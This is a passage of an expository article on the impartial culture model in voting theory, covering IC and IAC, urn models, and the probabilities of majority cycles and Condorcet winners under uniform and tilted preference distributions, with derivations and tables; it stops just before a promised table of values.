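# The impartial culture assumption in voting theory, and how results change when preferences are biased or asymmetric

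## What the impartial culture model assumes

Voting theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. Many of its best-known numerical results rest on a simple model of voters called impartial culture (IC), which draws each voter's ranking of the alternatives independently and at random, with every possible ranking equally likely. Theorists have used it to calculate how often majority rule produces contradictory results and how much power a single vote carries. Hardly anyone presents it as a description of a real electorate, and even Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), who defend its use as a benchmark in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters’ Preferences*, say that nobody has ever claimed it is realistic.

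### Rankings, majorities and cycles

When voters choose among three alternatives, A, B and C, a voter who likes A best, B next and C least holds the ranking ABC. There are six possible strict rankings, meaning rankings without ties. In general, m alternatives have m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 strict rankings, so four alternatives have 24.

A *profile* records which voter holds which ranking, while a *tally* records only how many voters hold each one. Terminology varies in the literature. Gehrlein and Lepelley call a tally a "voting situation", and Gehrlein (1983), in *Condorcet's Paradox*, calls it a "voter profile". The distinction matters because many profiles can share one tally. The result under majority rule depends only on the tally, but a probability model must distinguish between the two, as the discussion of IAC below will show.

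The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the standard example of what can go wrong in 1785. Gehrlein and Lepelley reproduce his tally of 60 voters:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| ABC | 23 |
| BCA | 17 |
| CAB | 10 |
| CBA | 8 |
| BAC | 2 |

When the alternatives are compared two at a time, A beats B by 33 to 27, because the 23 voters with ABC and the 10 with CAB rank A above B. B beats C by 42 to 18, but C beats A by 35 to 25. This is a *majority cycle*, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever alternative the group picks, a majority prefers another.

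Each of the 60 voters has a consistent ranking, and the inconsistency arises only because a different set of voters makes up each of the three majorities. A small change in preferences would remove it. If the ten CAB voters ranked the alternatives ACB instead, A would beat C by 35 to 25 and would still beat B. A would then be the *Condorcet winner*, the alternative that beats every other one in head-to-head majority votes. Condorcet argued that a group should elect such an alternative whenever it has one.

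To estimate how often a group will have none, we have to know or assume how likely each tally is.

### Three assumptions in one

A *culture* is a probability distribution over rankings from which each voter's ranking is drawn. For three alternatives, it consists of six probabilities, one for each possible ranking, that add up to one. An electorate of n voters is a sample of size n from the culture.

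The impartial culture model assumes that each voter independently draws a ranking of the m candidates, with all m! rankings equally likely. This combines three assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

The model assumes that voters rank the alternatives independently, so knowing one person's ranking gives no information about anyone else's. It leaves out the influence of families, parties and news broadcasts.

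The model assumes that all voters draw their preferences from the same distribution, so there are no safe seats and no groups of voters with known loyalties. An electorate can be balanced as a whole without meeting this assumption. If one voter is certain to prefer A and another is certain to prefer B, they are balanced on average but always disagree, whereas two voters who draw independently from a balanced distribution agree half the time.

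The shared distribution is uniform, so every ranking is equally likely and no alternative has an advantage. This includes rankings that would seem odd to someone who knew what the alternatives were. For example, a voter choosing among a socialist, a liberal and a conservative is as likely to rank the liberal last as first.

The model also assumes that voters have strict rankings, with no ties, and that they vote according to their true preferences. These two conditions usually go unstated, but Gehrlein makes them explicit.

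Together, the assumptions make every profile equally likely. With three voters and three alternatives there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, each with probability 1/216. With n voters and m alternatives, each profile has probability (1/m!) raised to the power n. Tallies are not equally likely, because some can arise from more profiles than others. Only one profile gives the tally in which all three voters hold ABC, but six profiles give the tally with one voter each for ABC, BCA and CAB, because the three rankings can be assigned to the three voters in six ways. IC therefore makes the second tally six times as likely as the first. In large electorates, nearly all the probability is on tallies in which the six rankings have almost equal support.

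### Two alternatives: the fair coin

With two alternatives, the only rankings are AB and BA, each with probability one half, so every voter in effect flips a fair coin. If the alternatives are "yes" and "no" to a proposal, this is the starting point of the theory of voting power, which concerns how likely a single vote is to change the outcome. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, call the assumption "random voting" and identify it as the explicit or implicit basis of indexes such as Banzhaf's.

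However many alternatives there are, each voter's preference between any two of them is still a fair coin flip under IC, because exactly half of all strict rankings put A above B. But these flips are not all independent, since a voter who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. This restriction makes cycles rarer than they would be if majorities on different pairs were independent.

### Balance without uniformity

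Calculations about majorities often need less than full uniformity, and two wider classes of culture capture what they do need.

In a *dual culture*, each ranking is exactly as likely as its reverse. With three alternatives, ABC and CBA have the same probability, as do ACB and BCA, and BAC and CAB, but the three pairs may have different probabilities. Impartial culture is the special case in which all six rankings are equally likely. Gehrlein and Lepelley point to the opposite extreme, in which half the probability falls on ABC and half on CBA. Every voter then ranks B second, so the alternatives are not treated symmetrically, but a random voter is still equally likely to prefer either alternative in any head-to-head comparison.

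A *pairwise-tied culture* is defined by that last property alone: for every pair, each alternative is equally likely to be preferred. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, use the usual name, "culture of indifference". That name is misleading because only the culture as a whole is evenly balanced, and the individual voters may all have firm opinions.

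Every dual culture is pairwise-tied, since each ranking with A above B has an equally probable reverse with B above A. For three alternatives and strict rankings, the converse also holds. The three pairs of alternatives give three equations in the six ranking probabilities, and these are satisfied only if each ranking is as probable as its reverse. With four alternatives, a culture can be tied on every pair without being dual, because the six pairs of alternatives give only six equations, while there are twelve pairs of opposite rankings. This can also happen with three alternatives if voters may rank two of them equal.

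### Equally likely tallies, and the urn

Under *impartial anonymous culture* (IAC), every possible tally, rather than every possible profile, is equally likely. Despite its name, IAC is not a culture in the sense above, because no fixed set of probabilities for the individual voter produces this distribution.

The difference from IC is easiest to see in a tiny electorate. Three voters and three alternatives allow 216 profiles but only 56 tallies. Sorting them by how far the voters agree gives:

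| Agreement among three voters | IC | IAC |
|---|---|---|
| All hold the same ranking | 6/216 = 2.8% | 6/56 = 10.7% |
| Exactly two hold the same ranking | 90/216 = 41.7% | 30/56 = 53.6% |
| All hold different rankings | 120/216 = 55.6% | 20/56 = 35.7% |

Voters resemble each other more under IAC than under IC. Gehrlein and Fishburn describe the same difference in *Condorcet's Paradox and Anonymous Preference Profiles* (1976), which compares the two models at length. They write that IC puts considerably more weight on tallies near the centre, where all rankings have similar support.

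IC is equivalent to drawing balls from an urn that holds six balls, each a different colour, with one colour for each ranking. Each voter gets the ranking of a randomly drawn ball, which is then put back. Since the contents never change, every draw is independent and uniform. Suppose instead that each ball is returned along with one more of the same colour. If the first voter drew ABC, two of the seven balls are now ABC, and the second voter draws ABC with probability 2/7 instead of 1/6. Gehrlein and Lepelley credit Berg (1985) with the observation that this altered urn yields exactly IAC.

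A short calculation shows why. Suppose n voters draw, and n₁ of them end up with the first ranking, n₂ with the second, up to n₆. The urn holds 6 balls at the first draw, 7 at the second and n + 5 at the last, and the number of balls of a given colour grows by one each time that colour comes up. The probability of one particular sequence of draws is therefore

n₁! × n₂! × … × n₆! / (6 × 7 × … × (n + 5)).

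The number of sequences that lead to this tally is n!/(n₁! × n₂! × … × n₆!). When this is multiplied by the probability of each sequence, the factorials of the individual counts cancel, which leaves n!/(6 × 7 × … × (n + 5)) for every tally. For n = 3 this is 1/56, as in the table.

With three alternatives, each IAC voter considered alone has a one-in-six chance of holding any given ranking, just as under IC. The models differ only in that IAC voters' preferences are dependent, and no choice of separate probabilities for independent voters can reproduce this. For example, with two voters and two alternatives, A and B, IAC gives probability 1/3 to both preferring A, 1/3 to a split and 1/3 to both preferring B. If the voters were independent, with probabilities p and q of preferring A, then pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) would both have to equal 1/3. That requires p + q = 1, but then pq can be at most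 1/4.

IAC can also be generated by choosing the culture itself at random, with all possible cultures equally likely, and then having voters draw their preferences from it independently. Gehrlein and Lepelley trace this method to a 1981 paper by Gehrlein. With two alternatives, all voters share one unknown probability of voting yes, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The Shapley-Shubik index, a rival to Banzhaf's measure of voting power, corresponds to this assumption.

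Adding more balls to the urn after each draw, such as two or ten, makes the dependence between votes stronger. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) calls the number added homogeneity, and *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) calls it contagion. The 2025 paper still includes IC, IAC and the urn among the standard ways of generating artificial elections.

### Where the assumption came from

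The model has two lines of descent, one for rankings and one for yes-or-no votes.

*A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation* (2021) credits the ranking version to the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, in 1952. According to Monjardet's *Liminary on Guilbaud’s 1952 paper*, the economist Kenneth Arrow had published *Social Choice and Individual Values* the year before and came to Paris that June to lecture on it. Guilbaud's paper appeared in the same journal issue as the translated lecture, and placed Arrow's work in a line of thought going back to Rousseau and Condorcet. English-speaking readers mostly cited the paper for one formula, the limiting probability of a cycle among three options, which Guilbaud said only that one computes by the usual methods. He was calculating what share of all possible assignments of rankings to people produces a cycle, rather than describing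 voters.

In 1968 Garman and Kamien, and separately Niemi and Weisberg, extended the calculation. According to Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, both pairs calculated probabilities for small electorates and noticed that the margins between alternatives approach a multivariate normal distribution as the number of voters grows, which made larger numbers of alternatives tractable. Gehrlein and Fishburn remarked in 1976 that the assumption of equally likely profiles "is often termed" impartial culture. IAC dates from the same years, and the usual references for it are Kuga and Nagatani (1974) and Gehrlein and Fishburn's paper.

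The coin-flip version is older. As *LS Penrose's limit theorem* sets out, Lionel Penrose defined a voter's power in 1946 as the probability of being able to influence a decision either way when all the others vote independently and are equally likely to choose yes or no. The idea did not spread, and Felsenthal and Machover (2005) recount in *Voting power measurement* how several people reinvented it without knowing of their predecessors. One was the lawyer John Banzhaf, who came to it in 1965 through the American constitutional principle of "one person, one vote".

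### How the assumptions can fail

Real preferences might depart from the model in at least four ways, and they do not all do the same damage.

A culture may make some rankings more probable than others. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) uses the *perturbed culture*, in which each voter adopts one fixed reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise draws a ranking uniformly at random. With three alternatives and θ = 0.1, the reference ranking has probability 0.25 and each of the other five has probability 0.15. When θ = 0, the model is IC.

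Voters may be biased toward one of two alternatives, meaning that they prefer it with probability greater than one half. This often happens when some rankings are more likely than others. In the perturbed culture just described, for example, a voter agrees with the reference ranking on any given pair with probability 0.55. But a culture split evenly between ABC and CBA has no such bias, even though it is about as far from uniform as a balanced culture can be.

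Voters may be indifferent between alternatives. A ranking that allows ties is called a *weak order*, and three alternatives have 13 of them: the six strict rankings, three with a tie for first place, three with a tie for last, and one with all three tied. Some authors use the name impartial culture for a uniform draw from all 13, which is a different model and gives different results.

Finally, voters' opinions may move together, as in the urn with extra balls. Another example is a *common swing*, where an event such as a scandal or a recession shifts many voters in the same direction at once. Independent coin flips largely cancel out in a big electorate, leaving the share voting yes close to one half, but a common swing does not cancel out however many people vote.

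## How often majorities cycle when every ranking is equally likely

With three alternatives and an odd number of voters, majority rule produces either a Condorcet winner or a cycle. Under impartial culture, the probability of a cycle is 5.6% with three voters and rises towards 8.77% as the electorate grows. Both figures come from short calculations, which also show why adding voters never makes cycles rare in this model.

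### Three voters

Suppose that, among three voters, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each of these preferences needs at least two supporters, which makes at least six agreements in total. A voter with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so every voter must agree with exactly two, and each preference must have exactly one dissenter.

With three voters and three candidates, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A only if each voter holds exactly two of those preferences. The rankings that contain two of them are ABC, BCA and CAB. Each reverses a different preference, and at most one voter can reverse any given preference, so each ranking must belong to a different voter, which gives six profiles. The opposite cycle requires CBA, ACB and BAC, which gives another six. Twelve of the 216 equally likely profiles therefore cycle, a probability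 of 1/18.

The six profiles that produce each cycle all have the same tally. Under IAC, only two of the 56 tallies produce a cycle, so the probability is 2/56 = 1/28, or 3.6%. This is lower than 5.6% because a three-voter cycle requires three different rankings, and voters are more likely to share a ranking under IAC.

### The limit for large electorates

For larger electorates, we can give each voter a score on each pair. On A–B, a voter scores +1 for preferring A and −1 for preferring B, so the scores add up to A's margin over B. We score B–C and C–A the same way. Because the pairs run around the cycle, the majorities cycle exactly when all three margins have the same sign.

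Under IC, a voter's score on each pair has mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between two scores equals their average product. The scores on A–B and B–C agree for two of the six rankings, ABC (both +1) and CBA (both −1), and differ for the other four, so their correlation is (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. A voter who ranks A above B has a one-in-three chance of also ranking B above C. By symmetry, the other two combinations of pairs have the same correlation.

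Harrison-Trainor works out these correlations for any number of alternatives and applies the central limit theorem. As the number of voters n grows, the margins divided by √n approach a joint normal distribution with the same correlations. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. For ρ = −1/3, this probability is 1/2 − arcsin(1/3)/π, or about 39.2%.

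One more step leads from pairs of margins to all three. Among three signs, either all three pairs match or exactly one pair does. If c is the probability of a cycle, the expected number of matching pairs is 3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c. It is also three times 39.2%. Setting the two equal gives

c = 1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.0877.

This is Guilbaud's limit. Each direction of the cycle has probability 4.39%, and each of the six consistent majority rankings has probability 15.2%. If the three margins were independent, all eight patterns of majority results would be equally likely and a quarter of elections would cycle. Cycles are nearly two thirds less common than that because each voter's ranking is consistent.

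### Why the figure does not shrink

Under IC, the vote shares on every pair of candidates approach 50–50 as the electorate grows, but this does not guarantee an orderly majority ranking. The standard deviation of each margin is √n votes, which is 100 votes (1% of the electorate) among 10,000 voters and 1,000 votes (0.1%) among a million.

The winner of a contest depends only on the sign of the margin, and dividing by √n doesn't change the sign. The rescaled margins have almost the same joint distribution in a town as in a country, so the probability that all three signs agree is almost the same too. A lasting majority preference for one alternative would add an amount proportional to n to the margin, which eventually exceeds the random variation, which grows only as √n. IC rules out any such preference, so every pair stays close enough to a tie for chance to decide the winner.

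*The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (Hazła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) studies elections under IC in which every margin is at most d votes, with d much smaller than √n. With three alternatives and a million voters, for instance, a typical margin is in the hundreds or about a thousand, and the condition might require all three contests to be decided by at most 50 votes. Under this condition, every pattern of majorities becomes equally likely in the limit, and the probability of a cycle with three alternatives rises from 8.77% to 25%.

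This follows from the shape of the joint normal distribution. Its correlations make the density lower in the two cyclic directions than in the other six, but this matters only at distances from the centre comparable to √n. Very close to the centre the density is almost flat, so all eight combinations of signs are equally likely there. For m alternatives, a given alternative then wins all its m − 1 contests with probability 1/2^(m−1), and a Condorcet winner exists with probability m/2^(m−1).

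Such elections are rare under IC. With three alternatives, the probability that all three margins fall within d is roughly proportional to (d/√n)³. Hazła and colleagues suggest that close elections may be more common in practice than under IC. Their result is mainly useful as a conditional statement that, under IC, learning that all three contests were extremely close nearly triples the probability of a cycle.

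### Electorates of moderate size

The limit is a good approximation even for quite small groups. The table gives the probability of a cycle among three alternatives. The IC figures come from Harrison-Trainor's compilation, and the IAC figures come from a formula derived below.

| Voters | IC | IAC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.56% | 3.57% |
| 5 | 6.94% | 4.76% |
| 7 | 7.50% | 5.30% |
| 9 | 7.80% | 5.59% |
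| 15 | 8.20% | 5.96% |
| Limit | 8.77% | 6.25% |

The IC column rises at every step. In 1974 Jerry Kelly conjectured that this always happens, meaning that for any fixed number of alternatives from three up, adding two voters makes a Condorcet winner less likely. He also conjectured that adding an alternative has the same effect. Fishburn, Gehrlein and Maskin record that Kelly thought proofs would be important contributions to the voting literature, and discussed why they would be difficult. In October 2026, *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates* proved both conjectures for every odd number of voters.

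With an even number of voters, two alternatives can tie, and an alternative that ties a contest is not a Condorcet winner in the strict sense. Under IC a given pair ties with probability of about 0.8/√n, or 8% with 100 voters. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, calculate how fast the probability that a given alternative is the Condorcet winner approaches its limit. The main correction is of order 1/√n, with a coefficient that depends only on whether n is odd or even. For the odd electorates in the table, the gap closes faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n, from 3.2 percentage points with three voters to 0.6 with fifteen.

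### The exact formula under IAC

When all tallies are equally likely, the probability of a cycle is the fraction of tallies that produce one. With n = 2j + 1 voters, a majority needs j + 1. For majorities to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, at most j voters can disagree with each preference.

Voters with ABC, BCA or CAB dissent from one of the three preferences, and voters with any other ranking dissent from two. If y voters have these other rankings, there are n + y dissents in total. A cycle allows at most 3j, and n = 2j + 1, so there are 3j − (2j + 1) − y = j − 1 − y dissents to spare. The spare dissents on each of the three preferences and the numbers of voters with CBA, ACB and BAC are therefore six non-negative whole numbers that add up to j − 1.

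Conversely, any six such numbers determine how many voters hold ABC, BCA and CAB, and those three counts always come out positive. Cyclic tallies in this direction therefore correspond one to one with the ways of splitting j − 1 into six ordered parts, some of which may be zero. There are C(j + 4, 5) such ways, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Doubling this for the opposite cycle and dividing by the total of C(n + 5, 5) tallies gives

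(n − 1)(n + 7) / (16(n + 2)(n + 4)).

For n = 3 this is 1/28, as before, and as n grows it approaches 1/16, or 6.25%.

Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability Calculations under the IAC Hypothesis*, derive the limit geometrically. The shares of the electorate holding each of the six rankings add up to one, so they define a point in a five-dimensional region. A beats both B and C in 5/16 of the region's volume. B and C each beat both of their rivals in another 5/16, so there is a Condorcet winner in 15/16 of the volume.

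Under IC, opinion is evenly balanced, and the 8.77% limit comes from random fluctuations around that balance. The 6.25% limit under IAC does not depend on contests being close to tied. The typical margin under IAC is a fixed share of the electorate, however large the electorate grows, and cycles occur because one sixteenth of all possible divisions of opinion are cyclic.

### More alternatives

With four or more alternatives, a Condorcet winner can coexist with a cycle further down. The two events "no Condorcet winner" and "some cycle" are then no longer the same. Harrison-Trainor gives the breakdown for four alternatives in a large electorate:

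| Pattern of majorities | Probability |
|---|---|
| A consistent ranking of all four | 73.95% |
| A Condorcet winner above a cycle of three | 8.50% |
| A cycle of three above an alternative that loses to all | 8.50% |
| A cycle through all four | 9.05% |

The two middle rows are equal because reversing every voter's ranking turns one pattern into the other, and IC gives a profile and its reversal the same probability. A Condorcet winner exists in the top two rows, which total 82.45%. With five alternatives, a Condorcet winner exists in 74.87% of elections, but majority rule ranks all five consistently in only 52.7%. As the number of alternatives grows, consistent full rankings become less common much faster than Condorcet winners do.

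The next table gives the probability of a Condorcet winner for up to ten alternatives. The right-hand column applies to elections in which every margin is far smaller than √n.

| Alternatives | Large electorate | Every contest nearly tied |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9123 | 0.7500 |
| 4 | 0.8245 | 0.5000 |
| 5 | 0.7487 | 0.3125 |
| 6 | 0.6848 | 0.1875 |
| 7 | 0.6308 | 0.1094 |
| 8 | 0.5849 | 0.0625 |
| 9 | 0.5455 | 0.0352 |
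| 10 | 0.5113 | 0.0195 |

The probability of having no winner is exactly twice as large with four alternatives (17.55%) as with three (8.77%). Counting matching signs, as in the derivation above, shows that this doubling holds for every odd number of voters.

The probabilities in the large-electorate column keep falling beyond ten alternatives. In *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* (2005), Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari prove that the limiting probability decreases with every added alternative and tends to zero. The decline is slow, and according to figures quoted by Hazła and colleagues, a Condorcet winner still exists about a quarter of the time with 27 alternatives. They also give Robert May's 1971 approximation, √(8π log m)/m for m alternatives, where log is the natural logarithm. It describes the eventual rate of decline but is still rough at 27 alternatives, where it gives 34% against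 a computed 25.5%.

May's approximation lets the number of voters, n, go to infinity before the number of alternatives, m, increases. In *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner*, Pittel (2025) lets both grow together, provided n is much larger than m⁴, and proves that the probability of a Condorcet winner still tends to zero. Pittel's upper bound has two parts. The first is of order √(log m) × log log m / m, only slightly above May's rate. The second is of order m²/√n and allows for the error in treating a finite electorate as if it were normally distributed. This second part shrinks to the order of 1/m only once n reaches about m⁶, so the bound is informative mainly for very large electorates. Pittel leaves open whether the condition n ≫ m⁴ can be relaxed.

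### Few voters and many alternatives

National elections have many voters and few candidates, but a small group may have to choose from a long list, as when friends pick a holiday rental from a website (Sauermann 2022, *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*). In this case the number of voters stays fixed at 2k − 1 while the number of alternatives m grows, and the normal approximation does not help.

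In 1971, May showed that with three voters and m alternatives, the probability that one alternative beats all the others is close to 2.78/√m when m is large, where the constant is π^(3/2)/2. With 10,000 alternatives, this is 2.8%. May also proved that the probability tends to zero for five or more voters, but nobody knew how fast until Sauermann showed, half a century later, that with 2k − 1 voters it declines in proportion to m^(−(k−1)/k). The exponent is −1/2 for three voters and −2/3 for five, and it approaches −1 as the number of voters grows.

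A rough argument explains the exponent. Let each of the 2k − 1 voters give every alternative an independent random score between 0 and 1 and rank the lowest score first. This reproduces IC exactly. Suppose every voter gives alternative A a score of about x, where x is small. A rival beats A if at least k voters give the rival a lower score, which has probability of order x^k. A has a reasonable chance of beating all m − 1 rivals only if x^k is at most about 1/m, so all 2k − 1 voters must give A a score below about m^(−1/k). For a given alternative, this has probability of order m^(−(2k−1)/k). Any of the m alternatives could be the Condorcet winner, so multiplying by m gives m^(−(k−1)/k). Sauermann's proof gives the exact limit, including the constant, and also covers alternatives that some voters like much more than others do. The same paper presents a culture that makes a Condorcet winner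 far less likely than IC does.

When no alternative beats all the others, voting theorists often look for the *Smith set*, the smallest group whose members each beat every alternative outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that alternative. In *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set under Impartial Culture*, Berchenko and Liu (2026) prove that under IC, with a fixed odd number of voters, three or more, the probability that the Smith set contains every alternative tends to one as m grows. The Smith set therefore almost never narrows the choice when m is large. When it contains every alternative, all m can be arranged in a single loop in which each beats the next.

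A Smith set of fixed size s has probability of order m^(−s(k−1)/k). With three voters (k = 2), a Smith set of three alternatives has probability of order m^(−3/2), compared with m^(−1/2) for a Condorcet winner. Sets of intermediate size are rarer, and the probability falls exponentially for sets that contain a fixed fraction of the alternatives, such as half. With many alternatives under IC, the Smith set therefore tends to be either a single winner or too large to narrow the choice usefully. It is usually too large, so requiring a voting rule to choose from it rarely rules out much.

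*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) applies the same mathematics to a fixed panel of people who rank many responses from a language model. Under IC and a family of less uniform cultures, the more responses the panel ranks, the less likely it is that one response beats every other by majority.

Selecting several alternatives at once makes it easier to satisfy a majority. In *Winning in the Limit*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) study how well a committee of fixed size can do when the number of voters is large but fixed and the number of alternatives tends to infinity. They call a committee α-winning if, for any alternative outside it, at least a share α of the voters prefer some member of the committee, though not necessarily the same member. An α-winning committee of c members almost certainly exists if α is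 below 1 − 1/c, and almost certainly does not if α is above it. Three members can therefore satisfy close to two thirds of the voters against every outsider. For two members the threshold is one half, and the theorem does not cover the case where α equals the threshold.

A stricter requirement is that, for each outsider, a share α of voters must prefer the same committee member to that outsider, though this member can differ from one outsider to the next. The threshold then drops to 1/2 − 1/(2c) for a committee of c members. This is one quarter for two members and one third for three, and it stays below one half for any fixed committee size.

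For a committee of one, both thresholds are zero. Lin and colleagues prove a version of this: with enough alternatives, every alternative almost certainly has some rival that all the voters, or all but one, prefer to it. But the number of alternatives needed can be enormous. By the rough scoring argument above, the probability of an exception is of order m^(−1/(n−1)) for n voters and m alternatives. With 101 voters, even a million alternatives would be far too few to make exceptions rare.

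The thresholds also depend on whether the number of voters or the number of alternatives grows. With a few alternatives and an unlimited number of voters, only one voter in three ranks a given outside alternative above both members of a two-member committee, so any two alternatives satisfy about two thirds of the voters. With a few voters and an unlimited number of alternatives, even the best pair cannot satisfy more than about half the voters, because a long enough list will contain an alternative that the other half prefers to both members.

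## How a small tilt towards some rankings changes the chance of a cycle

Under impartial culture, the probability of a cycle among three alternatives approaches 8.77% as the number of voters grows, because every pairwise contest stays close to a tie. If a culture favours some rankings even slightly, the probability in a large electorate may instead approach zero, one or a value in between, depending on which rankings it favours.

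### A steady advantage against random variation

In a perturbed culture with reference ranking ABC, each voter adopts ABC with probability θ and otherwise ranks the candidates at random. A voter then prefers A to B with probability (1 + θ)/2 and B to A with probability (1 − θ)/2. These probabilities differ by θ, so among n voters A's expected margin over B is θn votes. The expected margins of A over C and of B over C are also θn. The standard deviation of each margin is √(n(1 − θ²)), which for small θ is almost the same as the √n of impartial culture.

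As the electorate grows, the expected margin therefore eventually exceeds the random variation. With θ = 0.02, the reference ranking has probability 18.3% and each of the others 16.3%, and a voter prefers A to B with probability 0.51. The table shows the effect in electorates of different sizes. The last two columns use the normal approximation, which ignores ties.

| Voters | Expected margin of A over B | Standard deviation | A beats B | Cycle |
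|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 58% | 8.8% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 84% | 7.2% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 98% | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% | practically 0% |

A hundred voters are too few for the tilt to matter. The tilt begins to outweigh random variation at around n = 1/θ² voters, where the expected margin equals its standard deviation. That is 2,500 voters for θ = 0.02 and 10,000 for θ = 0.01, so halving the tilt quadruples the number of voters needed.

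The probability of a cycle has barely fallen at 2,500 voters because the tilt affects the two possible cycles differently. The cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A agrees with the reference ranking on two pairs out of three. At 2,500 voters its probability is 6.9%, up from 4.4% under IC, while that of the reverse cycle has dropped to 0.3%. The total falls sharply only once C rarely beats A.

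One of the two possible cycles requires C to beat A, and the other requires B to beat A. By the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent variables, each of these upsets has probability at most (1 − θ²)^(n/2). The probability of a cycle is therefore at most twice that, or roughly 2e^(−nθ²/2), which is less than 10⁻⁸⁶ for a million voters and θ = 0.02.

Adding alternatives makes little difference. The expected margin on every pair is still θn for any number of alternatives m, and the top alternative of the reference ranking fails to be the Condorcet winner with probability at most (m − 1)(1 − θ²)^(n/2). With ten alternatives, θ = 0.02 and 100,000 voters, fewer than one election in ten million lacks a Condorcet winner, compared with 49% of large elections under IC.

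The economists Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent proposed this model in 1967, and *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* credits Gehrlein with its name. According to Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Williamson and Sargent wanted to know whether Condorcet's paradox mattered in practice. The limiting probability that no Condorcet winner exists is positive at θ = 0 but zero for every θ > 0. Durand regards neither this model nor impartial culture as realistic, but the drop to zero shows how strongly the 8.77% figure depends on perfect balance.

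### Which tilts remove cycles and which create them

The perturbed culture pushes voters towards one consistent ranking. List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, considers tilts in any direction, using a test for cycles that List credits to Nicholas Miller. The test pairs each ranking with its reverse. Let a be the number of voters with ABC minus the number with CBA, let b be the number with BCA minus the number with ACB, and let c be the number with CAB minus the number with BAC. The margins are then:

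- A over B: a − b + c
- B over C: a + b − c
- C over A: b + c − a

All three are positive exactly when each of a, b and c is smaller than the sum of the other two, which is also the condition for three lengths to form a triangle. In Condorcet's tally of 60 voters, a, b and c are 15, 17 and 8, so the majorities cycle. The reverse cycle occurs when −a, −b and −c meet the same condition.

In a large electorate, the share of voters with each ranking is close to its probability in the culture, so we can apply the test to the probabilities themselves. List proves that the chance of a cycle tends to zero if these probabilities clearly fail the test in both directions, and to one if they clearly pass it in one direction.

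Both kinds of culture lie arbitrarily close to IC. Suppose we move a small probability from CAB to ABC. C loses ground to both A and B. A cycle requires C to beat one of them, so cycles vanish in large electorates even though A and B remain evenly matched. Suppose instead that we raise ABC, BCA and CAB to about 17.7% each and lower the other three rankings to about 15.7%. A voter now prefers A to B with probability 0.51, and likewise B to C and C to A. These are the same odds as in the perturbed culture with θ = 0.02, but here a million voters almost always produce a cycle.

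List therefore calls impartial culture (IC) "a rather unstable limiting case". It is an empirical question which kind of departure from it is more common, though List notes that the condition for cycles to vanish is much less demanding than the one for them to become certain. A small tilt away from IC that is equally likely to point in any direction leads to a cyclic culture 8.77% of the time. This figure equals Guilbaud's limit because the random variation in a large IC sample amounts to a small tilt with no preferred direction. The share is lower further from IC, and Gehrlein and Lepelley put it at one sixteenth over all possible cultures, the same as the IAC limit.

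Tsetlin and colleagues prove a related theorem that also covers voters who rank some alternatives equal. They assume three alternatives and a culture whose majority preferences are transitive, counting a tie as a weak preference both ways. The probability of a cycle can stay above zero as the electorate grows only if every pair is tied in the culture.

Suppose one pair isn't tied, and the culture prefers A to B. By transitivity, it also prefers A to C or C to B. One of the two possible cycles requires B to beat A. The other requires B to beat C and C to beat A, and the culture favours the opposite result in at least one of those contests. Each cycle therefore requires a result against a fixed advantage, so its probability tends to zero as the number of voters grows.

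Suppose a culture slightly prefers A to B, but C is tied with both. This culture fails the transitivity condition, because B is at least level with C, and C with A, yet B trails A. We can get such a culture from IC by shifting a little probability from CBA to ABC and the same amount from BAC to CAB. In a large electorate A then beats B almost surely, so a cycle occurs whenever B beats C and C beats A. The scores on those two pairs still have correlation −1/3, so the probability of a cycle is 1/4 − arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or 19.6%, more than double the probability under IC.

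### Tilts that leave every pair tied

When a tilt leaves every pair tied, cycles generally persist at every size of electorate, but their frequency changes.

For dual cultures with three alternatives, the argument that gave Guilbaud's limit works with one change. Let p₁ be the probability of ABC, which is also that of CBA. Let p₂ be the shared probability of BCA and ACB, and p₃ that of CAB and BAC, so that p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1/2. A voter's scores on A–B and B–C agree only for ABC and CBA, so their correlation is now 2p₁ − (1 − 2p₁) = 4p₁ − 1, and the two margins have the same sign with probability 1/2 − arcsin(1 − 4p₁)/π. Adding the corresponding terms for the other two combinations of pairs and setting the total equal to 1 + 2c, where c is now the probability of a cycle, gives

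c = 1/4 − (1/2π) × [arcsin(1 − 4p₁) + arcsin(1 − 4p₂) + arcsin(1 − 4p₃)].

Fishburn and Gehrlein derived this formula in 1980. B is in the middle of both ABC and CBA, so 2p₁ is the probability that a voter ranks B second. The other two terms concern C and A in the same way, so the probability of a cycle in a dual culture depends only on how often voters rank each alternative second. The following values come from Gehrlein and Lepelley's calculations.

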